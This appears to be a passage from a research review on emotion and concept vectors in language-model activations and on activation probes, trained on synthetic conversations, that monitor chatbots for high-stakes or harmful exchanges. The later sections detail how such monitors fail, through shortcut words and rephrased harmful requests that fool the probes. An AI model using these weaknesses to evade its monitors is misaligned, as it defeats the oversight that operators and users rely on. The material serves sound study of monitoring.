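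### How much comes from the choice of words

Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The embedding of "cold" is the same in "cold hands" and "cold beer". Hollowell built a second set of 171 vectors by averaging embeddings over the same stories, with the same subtraction and clean-up. These averages depend only on which tokens the stories contain and how often, so the vectors contain no information about word order or context.

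| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Similarity of all pairwise cosines to those at layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

Much of the arrangement is therefore present before the network has done any processing. The main exception is arousal, which emerges almost entirely in the layers. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found the same contrast in six Gemma 2 models of three sizes. The embeddings correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51 and with arousal at 0.12 to 0.18.

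This follow-up study also tested how well word counts alone can identify an emotion. Hollowell split the 100 topics into two halves and matched each emotion in one half to the most similar emotion in the other. Word counts picked the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time, even when the single-word names of the emotions were excluded. This was as accurate as matching by the models' activations. Claude evidently uses a distinctive vocabulary for nearly every emotion, even when it can't name the emotion.

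This resembles a result in *AxBench*, where a classifier that only counted words came close to the best detectors. A vector that relies on words like "trembling hands" should still work on natural text where people use them to describe fear. It would probably do worse on a terse message from a frightened person who mentions no symptoms. The layer-31 vectors have a considerably higher correlation with valence than the embeddings do, so the embedding result doesn't show that they respond only to vocabulary. Hollowell hasn't tested whether the layer-31 vectors use the same valence direction as the embeddings or a different one that happens to follow the same ratings.

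Claude's vocabulary is part of the limit mentioned earlier, that the vectors represent emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues also warned that vectors from stories may lean towards stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion. The results may also depend on which model writes the stories, so *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compares stories written by two other models. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a more basic doubt about whether the vectors in Claude track emotions. They might instead capture only the part of a richer description of the situation that happens to line up with emotion words.

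### Vectors built from human writing

The same recipe also works with natural examples. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 comments in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with emotion labels. They used two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. From each emotion's average activation, they subtracted the mean of the other seven averages:

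vₑ = μₑ − (1/7) Σ μₖ, over the seven other emotions k

The vector equals (8/7)(μₑ − μ), where μ is the mean of all eight averages, so it points in the same direction as one made by Hollowell's subtraction. They then removed the main directions of 12,810 neutral comments, again enough to cover half the variance.

Unlike Hollowell, Khan and colleagues had labels for their natural text and could measure detection directly. On 879 comments that they hadn't used to build the vectors, the clean-up raised the average AUROC across emotions and layers from 0.616 to 0.883 for the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 for the larger one.

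The clean-up made such a difference because a single direction accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text at the layers chosen for later tests. Suppose comments with an emotion differ from the rest by an average of 1 along one axis, where each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. Along a second axis, each group has a standard deviation of 10, and the two averages happen to differ by 0.3. The difference of means gives the second axis a weight of only 0.3, but the variation along that axis is large enough to hide most of the difference in emotion. If both axes follow bell curves, the AUROC is about 0.60. Removing the second axis raises it to 0.92.

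At the chosen layers, the AUROC was 0.876 and 0.896 for the seven emotions that GoEmotions shares with EmpatheticDialogues, a second collection. These figures may be slightly too high, because Khan and colleagues chose the layers using the same validation comments.

The vectors also carried information about other human writing. Khan and colleagues scored tweets on the eight vectors and trained a simple classifier on those scores alone to tell positive tweets from negative ones. It was right 88.7% of the time for the smaller model and 90.7% for the larger. With random directions in place of the emotion vectors, accuracy was 53% and 54%. On sentences from film reviews, accuracy with the emotion vectors was 82% and 79%. But telling positive from negative is much easier than telling "scared" from "unnerved", so these results are weak evidence of how well the vectors capture fine distinctions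 between emotions.

It is less clear whether the models themselves use these directions. When Khan and colleagues removed all the emotion directions from the activations, the models' accuracy at classifying tweets fell by more than 9 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 1 point. But the emotion directions account for more of the activation, so removing them is a larger change. With changes of equal size, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing random ones. For film reviews, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The emotion directions also overlap heavily with a direction for positive versus negative sentiment, which may explain the effect on tweets.

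Hollowell's vectors can't be judged against the AUROC near 0.9 that Khan and colleagues reported, because Hollowell didn't measure an AUROC on labelled text. Khan and colleagues built their vectors from human writing and Hollowell used stories, so neither study compared the two sources. The studies also used different models, and eight broad emotions are easier to separate than 171 that include many near-synonyms. The GoEmotions result shows that this recipe can produce good detectors for human writing when the examples are also human writing. It doesn't show how much accuracy is lost when the examples are stories.

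The closest thing to a direct comparison uses generated sentences instead of stories. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) located emotions in the activations of several language models, first using neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions, then using eight human-written collections, including GoEmotions, tweets, news headlines and old German plays. For a given emotion, the average activations from generated and human text pointed in similar directions, with mean cosines between 0.83 and 0.94. But classifiers restricted to the directions found in the generated sentences identified the emotion of human-written text 39% to 47% of the time, which is above chance but far from reliable.

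These two results are compatible, because a cosine between averages ignores how widely individual texts scatter around them. Averages for different emotions can also lie close together, and then a high cosine for matching emotions doesn't help tell the emotions apart. Reichman and colleagues found that the distances between activations were often distorted too, severely in about half the layers of one model. A low cosine can also be misleading. Xing, Liu and colleagues found cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 between vectors from stories and vectors from pictures, yet steering with either had similar effects (*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, 2026).

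A direct test would be to build both kinds of vector in one model and compare their AUROCs on labelled human writing from a third source. Hollowell proposes part of this test, repeating the story design with human-written vignettes to see whether the vectors stay the same.

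## Whether the definition changes with the source of the stimuli

If a vector captures a network's own concept of fear, it should hardly depend on who wrote the frightening stories used to build it. Researchers can test this without labelled natural text by building vectors for the same concepts from two writers' examples and comparing them. Agreement wouldn't prove that the vectors work on natural inputs, because the writers can share a habit, such as giving frightened characters a pounding heart. But a clear disagreement means that at least one set of vectors reflects something particular to its examples.

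### Two readers and two writers

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* applies the emotion-vector method to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then read both its own stories and the other model's. Like Hollowell, the study compared the two main directions among the vectors with people's ratings of valence and arousal. The table gives the highest correlation across layers.

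| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

(The paper's layer-by-layer values put two of the arousal peaks slightly higher, at 0.21 instead of 0.17 and 0.43 instead of 0.41.)

Valence correlations are high in all four conditions, but arousal correlations depend on which model wrote the stories. Averaged over the two readers, the arousal correlation is 0.43 with Gemma's stories and 0.19 with Apertus's. Averaged over the two sets of stories, it is 0.31 for both readers. If each model had read only its own stories, the correlations would have been 0.41 for Gemma and 0.17 for Apertus, and a researcher might have concluded that Gemma represents arousal and Apertus barely does, even though Apertus reaches 0.45 when it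 reads Gemma's stories.

The difference must come from the stories themselves, because the models don't do better with stories they wrote. The average is 0.29 for a model's own stories and 0.33 for the other model's.

It is less clear which features of the stories matter. The study suggests that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily signs of arousal, but leaves an analysis of the texts to future work. The difference may also be partly due to chance. Hollowell used 1,200 stories per emotion and gave every emotion the same 100 topics. Nine stories per emotion can't cover 100 topics, so some emotions may have got calmer topics than others. Both readers would then show the same chance difference, because they read the same stories. A second collection from each writer would show whether the difference comes from the writer's habits or from this sample.

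The valence result also varies by layer more than the peak correlations suggest. At layer 12 of Gemma, the correlation is 0.06 with Apertus's stories and 0.77 with Gemma's own. At layer 13, it is about 0.80 with both. From layer 17 onwards, it never exceeds 0.21 with either. The overall arrangement of the vectors changes fairly little across these layers, so valence has probably moved to a less prominent direction instead of disappearing. Still, a researcher who looked only at the main direction at Hollowell's depth, two thirds of the way through the model, would have found almost no valence.

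### Six emotions from seven sources

Language models wrote both of those story collections, so the experiment can't show whether vectors from natural examples would differ. Xing and colleagues made a broader comparison of seven sources, covering six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Three sources were sets of stories, each written by a different model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL). Two were collections of labelled photographs of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB. The other two were sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes meant to evoke an emotion. The researchers built one vector per emotion from each source in each of three models that accept both text and pictures (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3), which gave 21 sets of six vectors.

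Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because their activation spaces may use different axes. Vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL have a cosine of about 0. Xing and colleagues therefore compared the relationships among the six emotion vectors within each set, such as whether fear is closer to surprise than to sadness. Rotating all six vectors together doesn't change these relationships.

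They used two measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the 15 possible pairs of emotions, computes the distance between the vectors in each pair as 1 minus their cosine, and finds the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts the mean of the six vectors from each of them. It then fills a 6 × 6 table with their dot products. If K and L are the tables for two sets,

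CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the two tables, read as lists of 36 numbers.

| Comparison | Number of pairs | Median CKA | Median RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, different model | 21 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Same model, different source | 63 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Changing the source therefore altered the arrangement of emotions more than changing the model did. A CKA of 0.90 indicates less similarity than it may seem to, since CKA is high even for unrelated sets because every vector has a large dot product with itself in both tables. The CKA between Qwen3-Max's stories and AffectNet in Qwen3-VL is 0.93, but the published variance shares imply that shuffling the emotion labels in one set would still give 0.76 on average. RSA isn't inflated in this way, and gives 0.61 for the same pair. But it uses only the order of the distances, so it can exaggerate small differences.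 If three distances are 1.18, 1.20 and 1.22 in one set and 1.22, 1.20 and 1.18 in the other, their rank correlation is −1.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) also found close agreement between models given the same text. For one set of passages about 21 emotions, rank correlations between five model families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Because all the models were given the same passages, their agreement could partly reflect a peculiarity of those passages, which makes it weaker evidence about emotion than the correlations suggest.

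The correlation with human arousal ratings again depended heavily on the source. Averaged over Xing and colleagues' three models, it ranged from 0.22 for generated portraits to 0.89 for RAF-DB, while the correlation for valence ranged from 0.53 to 0.97. For stories alone, the arousal correlation varied between models from 0.28 for Qwen3-Max to 0.80 for Qwen3-VL. Each correlation is computed from only six emotions, so one or two misplaced emotions can change it a lot.

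Choosing different examples from a single source could matter as much as changing the source. When the researchers kept only the stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL identified correctly, the arousal correlations rose from 0.25–0.30 to 0.77–0.83 for Qwen3-Max's stories and fell from 0.78–0.81 to 0.59–0.66 for Qwen3-VL's. Some of the change may be noise, because the filter left only 188 and 82 stories per emotion instead of 1,200.

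### Two collections of real faces

The two collections of real faces, RAF-DB and AffectNet, agree less by RSA than almost any other two sources, which suggests that natural examples don't give one stable answer. RAF-DB's median RSA with the other six sources is 0.04, while the median among those six is 0.75. AffectNet's arrangement of emotions is closer to that of every set of generated stories and pictures than to RAF-DB's.

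Most of the disagreement concerns disgust and fear. In vectors from AffectNet, disgust lies near anger, and fear lies near surprise, which matches how people tend to confuse these expressions. In vectors from RAF-DB, disgust lies nearer to happiness, and fear lies nearer to anger. All three models show the same pattern, so the difference comes from the photographs or their labels. Xing and colleagues suggest that the collections emphasise different visual forms of the same emotions, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

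RAF-DB is smaller, with 281 to 500 training images per class compared with AffectNet's 3,000. Size alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because random AffectNet subsets of 377 images per class had about the same RSA with Qwen3-Max's stories as the full set. The disagreement also depends on the measure, since vectors for the same emotion from the two collections have an average cosine of 0.55 to 0.65, which is high compared with the cosines between faces and stories.

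A definition can fail even on the kind of photograph used to produce it, as the RAF-DB disgust vector did. Among the 50 RAF-DB test photographs closest to this vector, only 6% to 16% showed disgust, depending on the model. Most of the rest showed happy or neutral faces. Happy faces make up 38.6% of the test collection, so many would appear by chance, but neutral faces were clearly over-represented. For AffectNet's disgust vector, 66% to 80% of the 50 closest AffectNet photographs showed disgust.

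The order reversed in a different test, in which Xing and colleagues subtracted the average activation, left out neutral faces, and assigned each photograph to the highest-scoring of the six emotions. This method correctly classified 48% to 60% of RAF-DB's disgusted faces using RAF-DB's vectors, and 30% to 37% of AffectNet's using AffectNet's. The result shows that a vector can be poor at picking disgusted faces out of a mixed collection and still help to distinguish disgust from five other emotions. It doesn't show that RAF-DB's vectors are better, because the test photographs differ.

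Accuracy also falls when the examples that define an emotion come from one natural collection and the test photographs come from the other. Classifiers built from RAF-DB identified the emotion in 38% to 42% of AffectNet photographs, against 17% for guessing, while vectors from AffectNet's own training photographs reached 51.4% in Qwen3-VL. A drop in accuracy between generated and natural examples is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy drops between two natural collections. The same problem arises with text, where a BERT neuron seemed to mean something different in each collection of human writing.

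### Different directions with similar effects

Within one model, vectors for the same emotion derived from two writers' stories have an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.71. Between vectors from stories and vectors from pictures, the average is 0.15 to 0.31. Xing and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for steering. They added an emotion vector to the activations at every position where the model was processing a photograph of a face, and asked the model how the person felt. They used only photographs that the model had labelled correctly without steering.

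In Qwen3-VL, vectors built from AffectNet's face photographs raised the log-probability of the matching emotion on AffectNet photographs by 4.96, and vectors built from the model's own stories raised it by 4.77. These increases multiply the emotion's probability by roughly 140 and 120. Random vectors of the same length raised the log-probability by only 0.19. The effects were smaller in the other two models, but story vectors again did about as well as face vectors (1.88 against 2.19 in InternVL3.5, and 1.20 against 1.29 in Ministral-3). On RAF-DB photographs, story vectors steered all three models slightly more strongly than face vectors.

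Two quite different directions can steer the model's answer in the same way if they share the component that affects it. Suppose the story vector is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the face vector is (0.5, 0, 0.87), which gives a cosine of 0.25. If the answer depends only on the first component, adding either vector has the same effect on it.

Xing and colleagues found evidence for such a shared part. They aligned the three models' activation spaces, averaged each emotion's vector over all 21 sets, and defined a shared subspace from the differences among the six averages. They then split Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into the parts inside and outside this subspace. At equal length, the inside part raised the matching emotion's log-probability by 5.39 and the outside part by 1.00.

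The parts that differ may still affect ranking. In the example, a detector built from the story vector adds 0.87 times the second number to every score. If that number varies among photographs for reasons unrelated to emotion, it makes the ranking worse, even though the vector steers well. Similar steering is therefore good evidence that the sources share something the model uses, but weak evidence that their vectors would be equally good detectors.

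### Colour vectors made from drawn shapes

Colour allows a simpler test, because people seldom disagree about whether a rose is red. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, built vectors for six colours from computer-drawn shapes on white backgrounds, with a single exact shade for each colour. They tested them on 60 photographs of real objects, ten for each colour. To make a model report colour B for an object of colour A, they changed each activation h from the photograph to

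h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

Here v_A and v_B are the two colours' vectors, scaled to length 1. If an activation contains 4 units of red, the change replaces them with 4 units of blue. A change counted as a success when the model named the new colour.

The researchers compared three ways of getting the vectors. The first took the difference between a concept's mean and the overall mean. The second used the weights of a trained probe. The third projected each probe vector onto the main directions in which the probe vectors varied.

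| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Raw probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, main directions only | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

The raw probes were more than 99% accurate at detecting colours in new drawn scenes, yet two of the three models almost never named the new colour when steered with them. The difference-of-means vectors also came from drawings, and they worked on photographs with varied lighting and shades, so the use of drawings alone does not explain the failure.

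This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the probes learned from scenes with several shapes while the averages came from images of one shape. Comparing the two versions of the probe is cleaner, since both used the same scenes. Discarding the extra directions raised the success rate in every model. Savietto and colleagues also used drawn scenes to test vectors for combinations such as "red square". Raw probes succeeded at most 2% of the time, while differences of means succeeded 36% to 78% of the time. Raw probes therefore fail at steering even on drawn scenes, which suggests that the failure comes more from the extraction method than from the stimuli.

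A likely reason is the tilt described in *Navigating Neural Space*, where a probe's weights lean away from the concept to cancel unrelated variation. The steering formula may add to the problem, because the size of the change it makes depends on h·v_A. A probe can separate colours well along a direction where h·v_A is small, and the formula would then barely alter the activation. Testing all the vectors with changes of equal size would show how much of the failure comes from the formula.

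The stimuli mattered much more for shape. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers again used vectors from drawings, this time to steer models' answers about the shapes of objects in photographs. Differences of means succeeded only 19.7%, 1.1% and 25.8% of the time in the three models. Savietto and colleagues think drawn shapes are too unlike natural ones, since a round pool has little in common with a plain circle on a white background. In Qwen2.5-VL, steering succeeded 86% of the time when the original object was a star and 68% when it was a heart, but 1% for squares and circles. Stars and hearts in photographs may often be printed or drawn symbols, which would make them more like the drawings that produced the vectors.

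### Which activations supply the vector

After choosing the examples, a researcher still has to choose which tokens' activations to use. Hollowell averaged over most of each finished story. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared several such choices in three chat models. The 20 target behaviours included mentioning coffee, using many emoji and refusing requests. The table gives the average share of responses that both showed the target behaviour and remained readable.

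| Source text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Averaging over different tokens of the same text could raise success from 0.248 to 0.426. The worst result came from averaging over an answer that already shows the behaviour, which is the choice most like averaging over finished stories. These scores are the best from a search over layers and steering strengths, but the best choice of tokens still beat the worst when the researchers chose the layer and strength on separate questions.

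Ye and colleagues argue that the most useful activations occur just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Activations from a prompt that stopped just before the answer, "small", steered much better than an average over text that included the answer. In another test, they removed the direction found just before the behaviour from vectors averaged over instructions, questions and answers, and success in Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.521 to 0.305.

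They measured steering, so their result doesn't show that averages over finished text make poor detectors. Khan and colleagues averaged over finished Reddit comments and reached an AUROC of nearly 0.9. The best activations for making a model write angrily may differ from the best ones for recognising anger in someone else's writing.

Differences in procedure can also look like differences between sources. Jeong built two sets of emotion vectors in each model, one from passages the model read and one from text it generated. The rank correlation between the arrangements of the two sets was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B, far below the agreement between different model families reading the same passages. Two versions of the generation procedure that differed in eight settings, including the number of prompts and the layer, agreed even less, with correlations of 0.02–0.03 in both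 models. When the versions differed only in how precisely the model's weights were stored, the correlations were 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

Jeong attributes these to method and precision, but the stimuli may cause some of them. When a model generates its own examples, a small numerical change can alter one word and then everything that follows, so the new vectors come from different texts. Saving the generated texts and running both versions of the model on them would separate the effect of the stimuli from those of method and precision.

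## How well probes trained on synthetic conversations detect the same thing in real ones

Emotion vectors are hard to judge on natural text because it lacks labels, but researchers who build probes to monitor chatbots can usually get labelled conversations to test on. They still tend to train the probes on synthetic conversations, because real examples are often scarce or private. On conversations from other sources, these probes lose little accuracy for some concepts but do barely better than guessing for others.

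### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a model's words or actions could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts from pairs of situations. In one pair, a teacher's class finds dead fish near a chemical plant that is dumping waste, and another teacher's class is losing interest in composting. GPT-4o wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible.

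Asking directly for high- and low-stakes texts had earlier produced texts that relied too much on particular words. The pairs didn't fully solve this. A classifier that only counts words correctly labeled 88.9% of the training data, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low. McKenzie and colleagues removed the texts containing the words that best predicted the label.

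The probes were trained on activations from Llama-3.3-70B and tested on six outside collections. Five are classed as natural: conversations with a chatbot, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The sixth, ToolACE, contains synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and averaged 0.916 on the six collections. A classifier that used only word counts did far worse than the probes on these collections, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

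The test was easier than real monitoring in that it left out ambiguous conversations, which a working monitor also has to score. GPT-4o labelled both the test conversations and the training texts, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded any that it rated as ambiguous. The remaining labels seem reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with them 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time.

An average of 0.916 can also make a probe seem more accurate than it is. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them and 999 low-stakes ones, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes to choose which conversations a more expensive system should check.

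Adding a few labelled conversations from the collection being monitored improved the probes considerably, and as few as 32 helped. With 256, probes first trained on the synthetic texts still did better than probes trained on the 256 alone.

### Three concepts and fourteen test sets

High stakes might be an unusually easy concept. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared it with two others, whether a chatbot's reply could harm a person and whether the reply does what the user asked. Four language models each wrote 600 conversations per concept from a general prompt, which gave only a definition and an example, and another 600 from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes for Gemma-3-27B on 10 to 590 of these conversations at a time, with eight random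 draws for most sizes.

The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four generators at 590 samples. The last column is for probes trained on samples from the test sets, always scored on conversations not used to train them.

| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | at least 0.98 |
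| Reply follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

Describing the expected conversations in the prompt raised the AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the generators, but by only 0.03 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. For high-stakes situations, the gain was 0.03 to 0.11. For harmful replies, it was at most 0.03, and with Llama-3.3-70B the detailed prompt made the probe slightly worse.

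A developer may not be able to match these gains, because Checkervarty wrote the descriptions knowing how the test sets had been built. Checkervarty also decided when to stop training by using separate labelled samples from the same sources as the test sets, so even the probes trained on generated text had some help from the test distributions.

Only four of the fourteen "real" test sets consist mainly of natural conversations or documents. The scores below are averages over the four generators, with the detailed prompt and 590 samples.

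| Concept | Test set | Origin | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Anthropic-HH | Natural: people's conversations with a chatbot | 0.969 |
| High-stakes | MT-Samples | Natural: medical reports | 0.980 |
| High-stakes | MTS-Dialog | Natural: doctor–patient dialogues | 0.964 |
| High-stakes | ToolACE | Synthetic: conversations with tool use | 0.820 |
| Harmful | Ant-HH | Natural: ordinary chatbot conversations and attempts to provoke harmful replies | 0.736 |
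| Harmful | AI-Dilemmas | Constructed: dilemmas turned into short exchanges | 0.930 |
| Harmful | Daily-Dilemmas | Constructed: dilemmas turned into short exchanges | 0.971 |
| Harmful | Refusal | Constructed: harmful replies paired with a standard refusal | 0.929 |
| Instruction | Harmless-refusal | Partly natural: chatbot conversations, with a standard refusal as the failed reply | 0.880 |
| Instruction | BBQ-substitution | Constructed from a test of social bias | 0.856 |
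| Instruction | MM-substitution | Constructed from human texts and a model's exaggerated rewrites | 0.884 |
| Instruction | HC-contradiction | Constructed from health questions and documents | 0.810 |
| Instruction | HC-context-drift | Constructed from the same health questions | 0.828 |
| Instruction | OIG-context-drift | Constructed: existing dialogues, with a repeated answer as the failed reply | 0.784 |

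Whether a test set is natural or synthetic doesn't predict the score. Three of the four highest scores are on natural sets, but so is the lowest. Among the high-stakes test sets, the only synthetic one, ToolACE, is the hardest, possibly because the stakes in it often depend on facts outside the conversation. For example, McKenzie and colleagues mention an agent that looks up a stock price, which is routine unless someone is about to trade on it.

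Some of the low scores may come from bad labels. When a language model audited disputed samples, it rejected the labels on about a fifth of those from ToolACE and a sixth of those from Ant-HH. In Ant-HH, most of the rejected labels described the user's request instead of the reply.

### Why more of the same samples may not help

Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number of training samples n increased:

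A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls how sharply it rises. At n = m the fraction is 1/2, so m is the number of samples that gives half the total gain. If L = 0.5, U = 0.9, m = 100 and k = 1, the AUROC is 0.7 with 100 samples and 0.8 with 300. The median m was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

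When m is large, a developer needs more samples, but when U is low, more samples of the same sort won't be enough.

To separate the two, Checkervarty trained probes on samples of a single kind, meaning samples written for, or taken from, one of the test sets. Real samples of the matching kind brought the fitted level to between 0.99 and 1.00. The corresponding levels for generated samples were 0.84 for instruction following, 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.96 for harmful replies. (The "real" samples come from the same sources as the test sets, so many of them are constructed too.)

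The levels for generated samples are extrapolated from curves that stop at 80 samples. A separate experiment, with up to 540 samples written for each test set, partly supports them. The fitted level was at least 0.97 for three of the six instruction sets, but only 0.78 to 0.85 for the other three.

Better descriptions helped more than extra samples. Claude Opus 5 read the real conversations for six of the test sets and wrote five new prompts for each set, some of which deliberately varied the content. Samples from these prompts raised the fitted level by up to 0.23 but left m almost unchanged. On Ant-HH, the fitted levels were 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for the detailed prompt. These levels are probably too high, because Claude had read the test conversations as well as the separate samples. Still, they suggest that the generators could write more useful conversations than they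 did from the original prompts.

Probes trained on matching real samples may do better partly because they learn how the test set was made. In the two refusal sets, every refusal comes from a template, so a probe can do well by recognising the template. A probe trained on real refusal samples was near chance on all the other instruction sets. When Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind of sample and scored it on the test sets for the other kinds, real samples had little or no advantage. The median AUROC was 0.63 with real samples and 0.66 with generated ones for instruction following, 0.74 and 0.73 for harmful replies, and 0.87 and 0.80 for high-stakes situations.

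Mixing all the kinds of conversation makes the comparison more realistic, because a developer rarely knows which kind will come next. The generated samples in this table come from the detailed prompt.

| Concept | Samples | Generated (range over generators) | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 80 | 0.911–0.925 | 0.903 |
| High-stakes | 590 | 0.926–0.948 | 0.961 |
| Harmful | 80 | 0.802–0.892 | 0.928 |
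| Harmful | 170 | 0.836–0.911 | 0.948 |
| Instruction | 80 | 0.602–0.803 | 0.789 |
| Instruction | 350 generated, 300 real | 0.680–0.899 | 0.969 |

For high-stakes situations, probes trained on 80 generated samples did slightly better than probes trained on 80 real ones. This may be because the detailed prompt covered the four kinds equally, while more than half of the real samples came from one chatbot collection. With more samples, real data did better for every concept.

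Even a good description may leave out some of what makes real conversations difficult. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. The simulated users tended to miss the friction that real people bring to a conversation. The paper is about evaluating chatbots, not training probes, but a probe trained only on smooth conversations could well do worse on difficult ones.

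### How many samples a mixture needs

Instruction probes need more data mainly because training on one kind of sample does little to help them detect the others. For a single kind, the median m was similar for all three concepts, at 11 generated samples for instruction following and about 7 each for harmful replies and high-stakes situations. For the whole mixture, it was 117 for instruction following, 18 for harmful replies and 8 for high-stakes situations.

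Checkervarty calls the ratio of these two numbers R. If all kinds are interchangeable, R is 1. If only the matching kind helps, and the mixture contains equal amounts of K kinds, one sample in K is useful, so R is K.

Measuring R takes labelled test data, which a developer may not have. Checkervarty therefore estimates it from T, the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of generated sample and tested on the other kinds in the same generated collection:

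R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This is a straight line from perfect transfer, where T = 1 and R = 1, to transfer no better than guessing, where T = 0.5 and R = K.

For instruction following, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3, while the measured median was about 5. For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.98, so R = 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12, close to the measured 1.2. Multiplying R by the number needed for a single kind gives an m of about 33 for instruction following and 8 for high-stakes situations. The estimate for high-stakes situations is right, but the one for instruction following is less than a third of the measured 117. The estimate from generated samples was within a factor of two of the measured value for eight of the thirteen individual test sets.

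The estimate for instruction following is probably low because T is too high. The probes scored 0.80 on other generated kinds but only 0.66 on the test sets for those kinds. The drop was similar for harmful replies (0.86 to 0.73) and high-stakes situations (0.98 to 0.80). Using 0.66 in the formula gives an R of 4.4, much closer to the measured value. But using 0.80 for high-stakes situations gives 2.2, which is too high, so the formula is only a rough guide.

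These drops suggest how much easier a test becomes when the same language model wrote both the training and the test conversations.

More training data from one generator can make a probe worse. With Llama-3.3-70B's general-prompt samples, the average AUROC for instruction following peaked at 0.778 with 80 samples and fell to 0.712 with 590. Checkervarty doesn't isolate the cause, but the probe may have been learning more about Llama's writing than about instructions.

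### Shortcuts in the wording

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it, like the style in the earlier two-number example. A shortcut in a monitoring probe is often a word or phrase.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on messages they wrote by hand and found that particular words could cause errors. The probe classed a message about taking a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not once they removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious case.

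Probes can also learn shortcuts from data that isn't synthetic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on existing public collections to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were mostly over 95% accurate.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their form, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one for bread-making instructions. The probes still classified most of the rewritten requests as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8% to 37%. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form, accuracy recovered to 83% to 100%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are phrased. They also reacted to single words, giving false alarms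 on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

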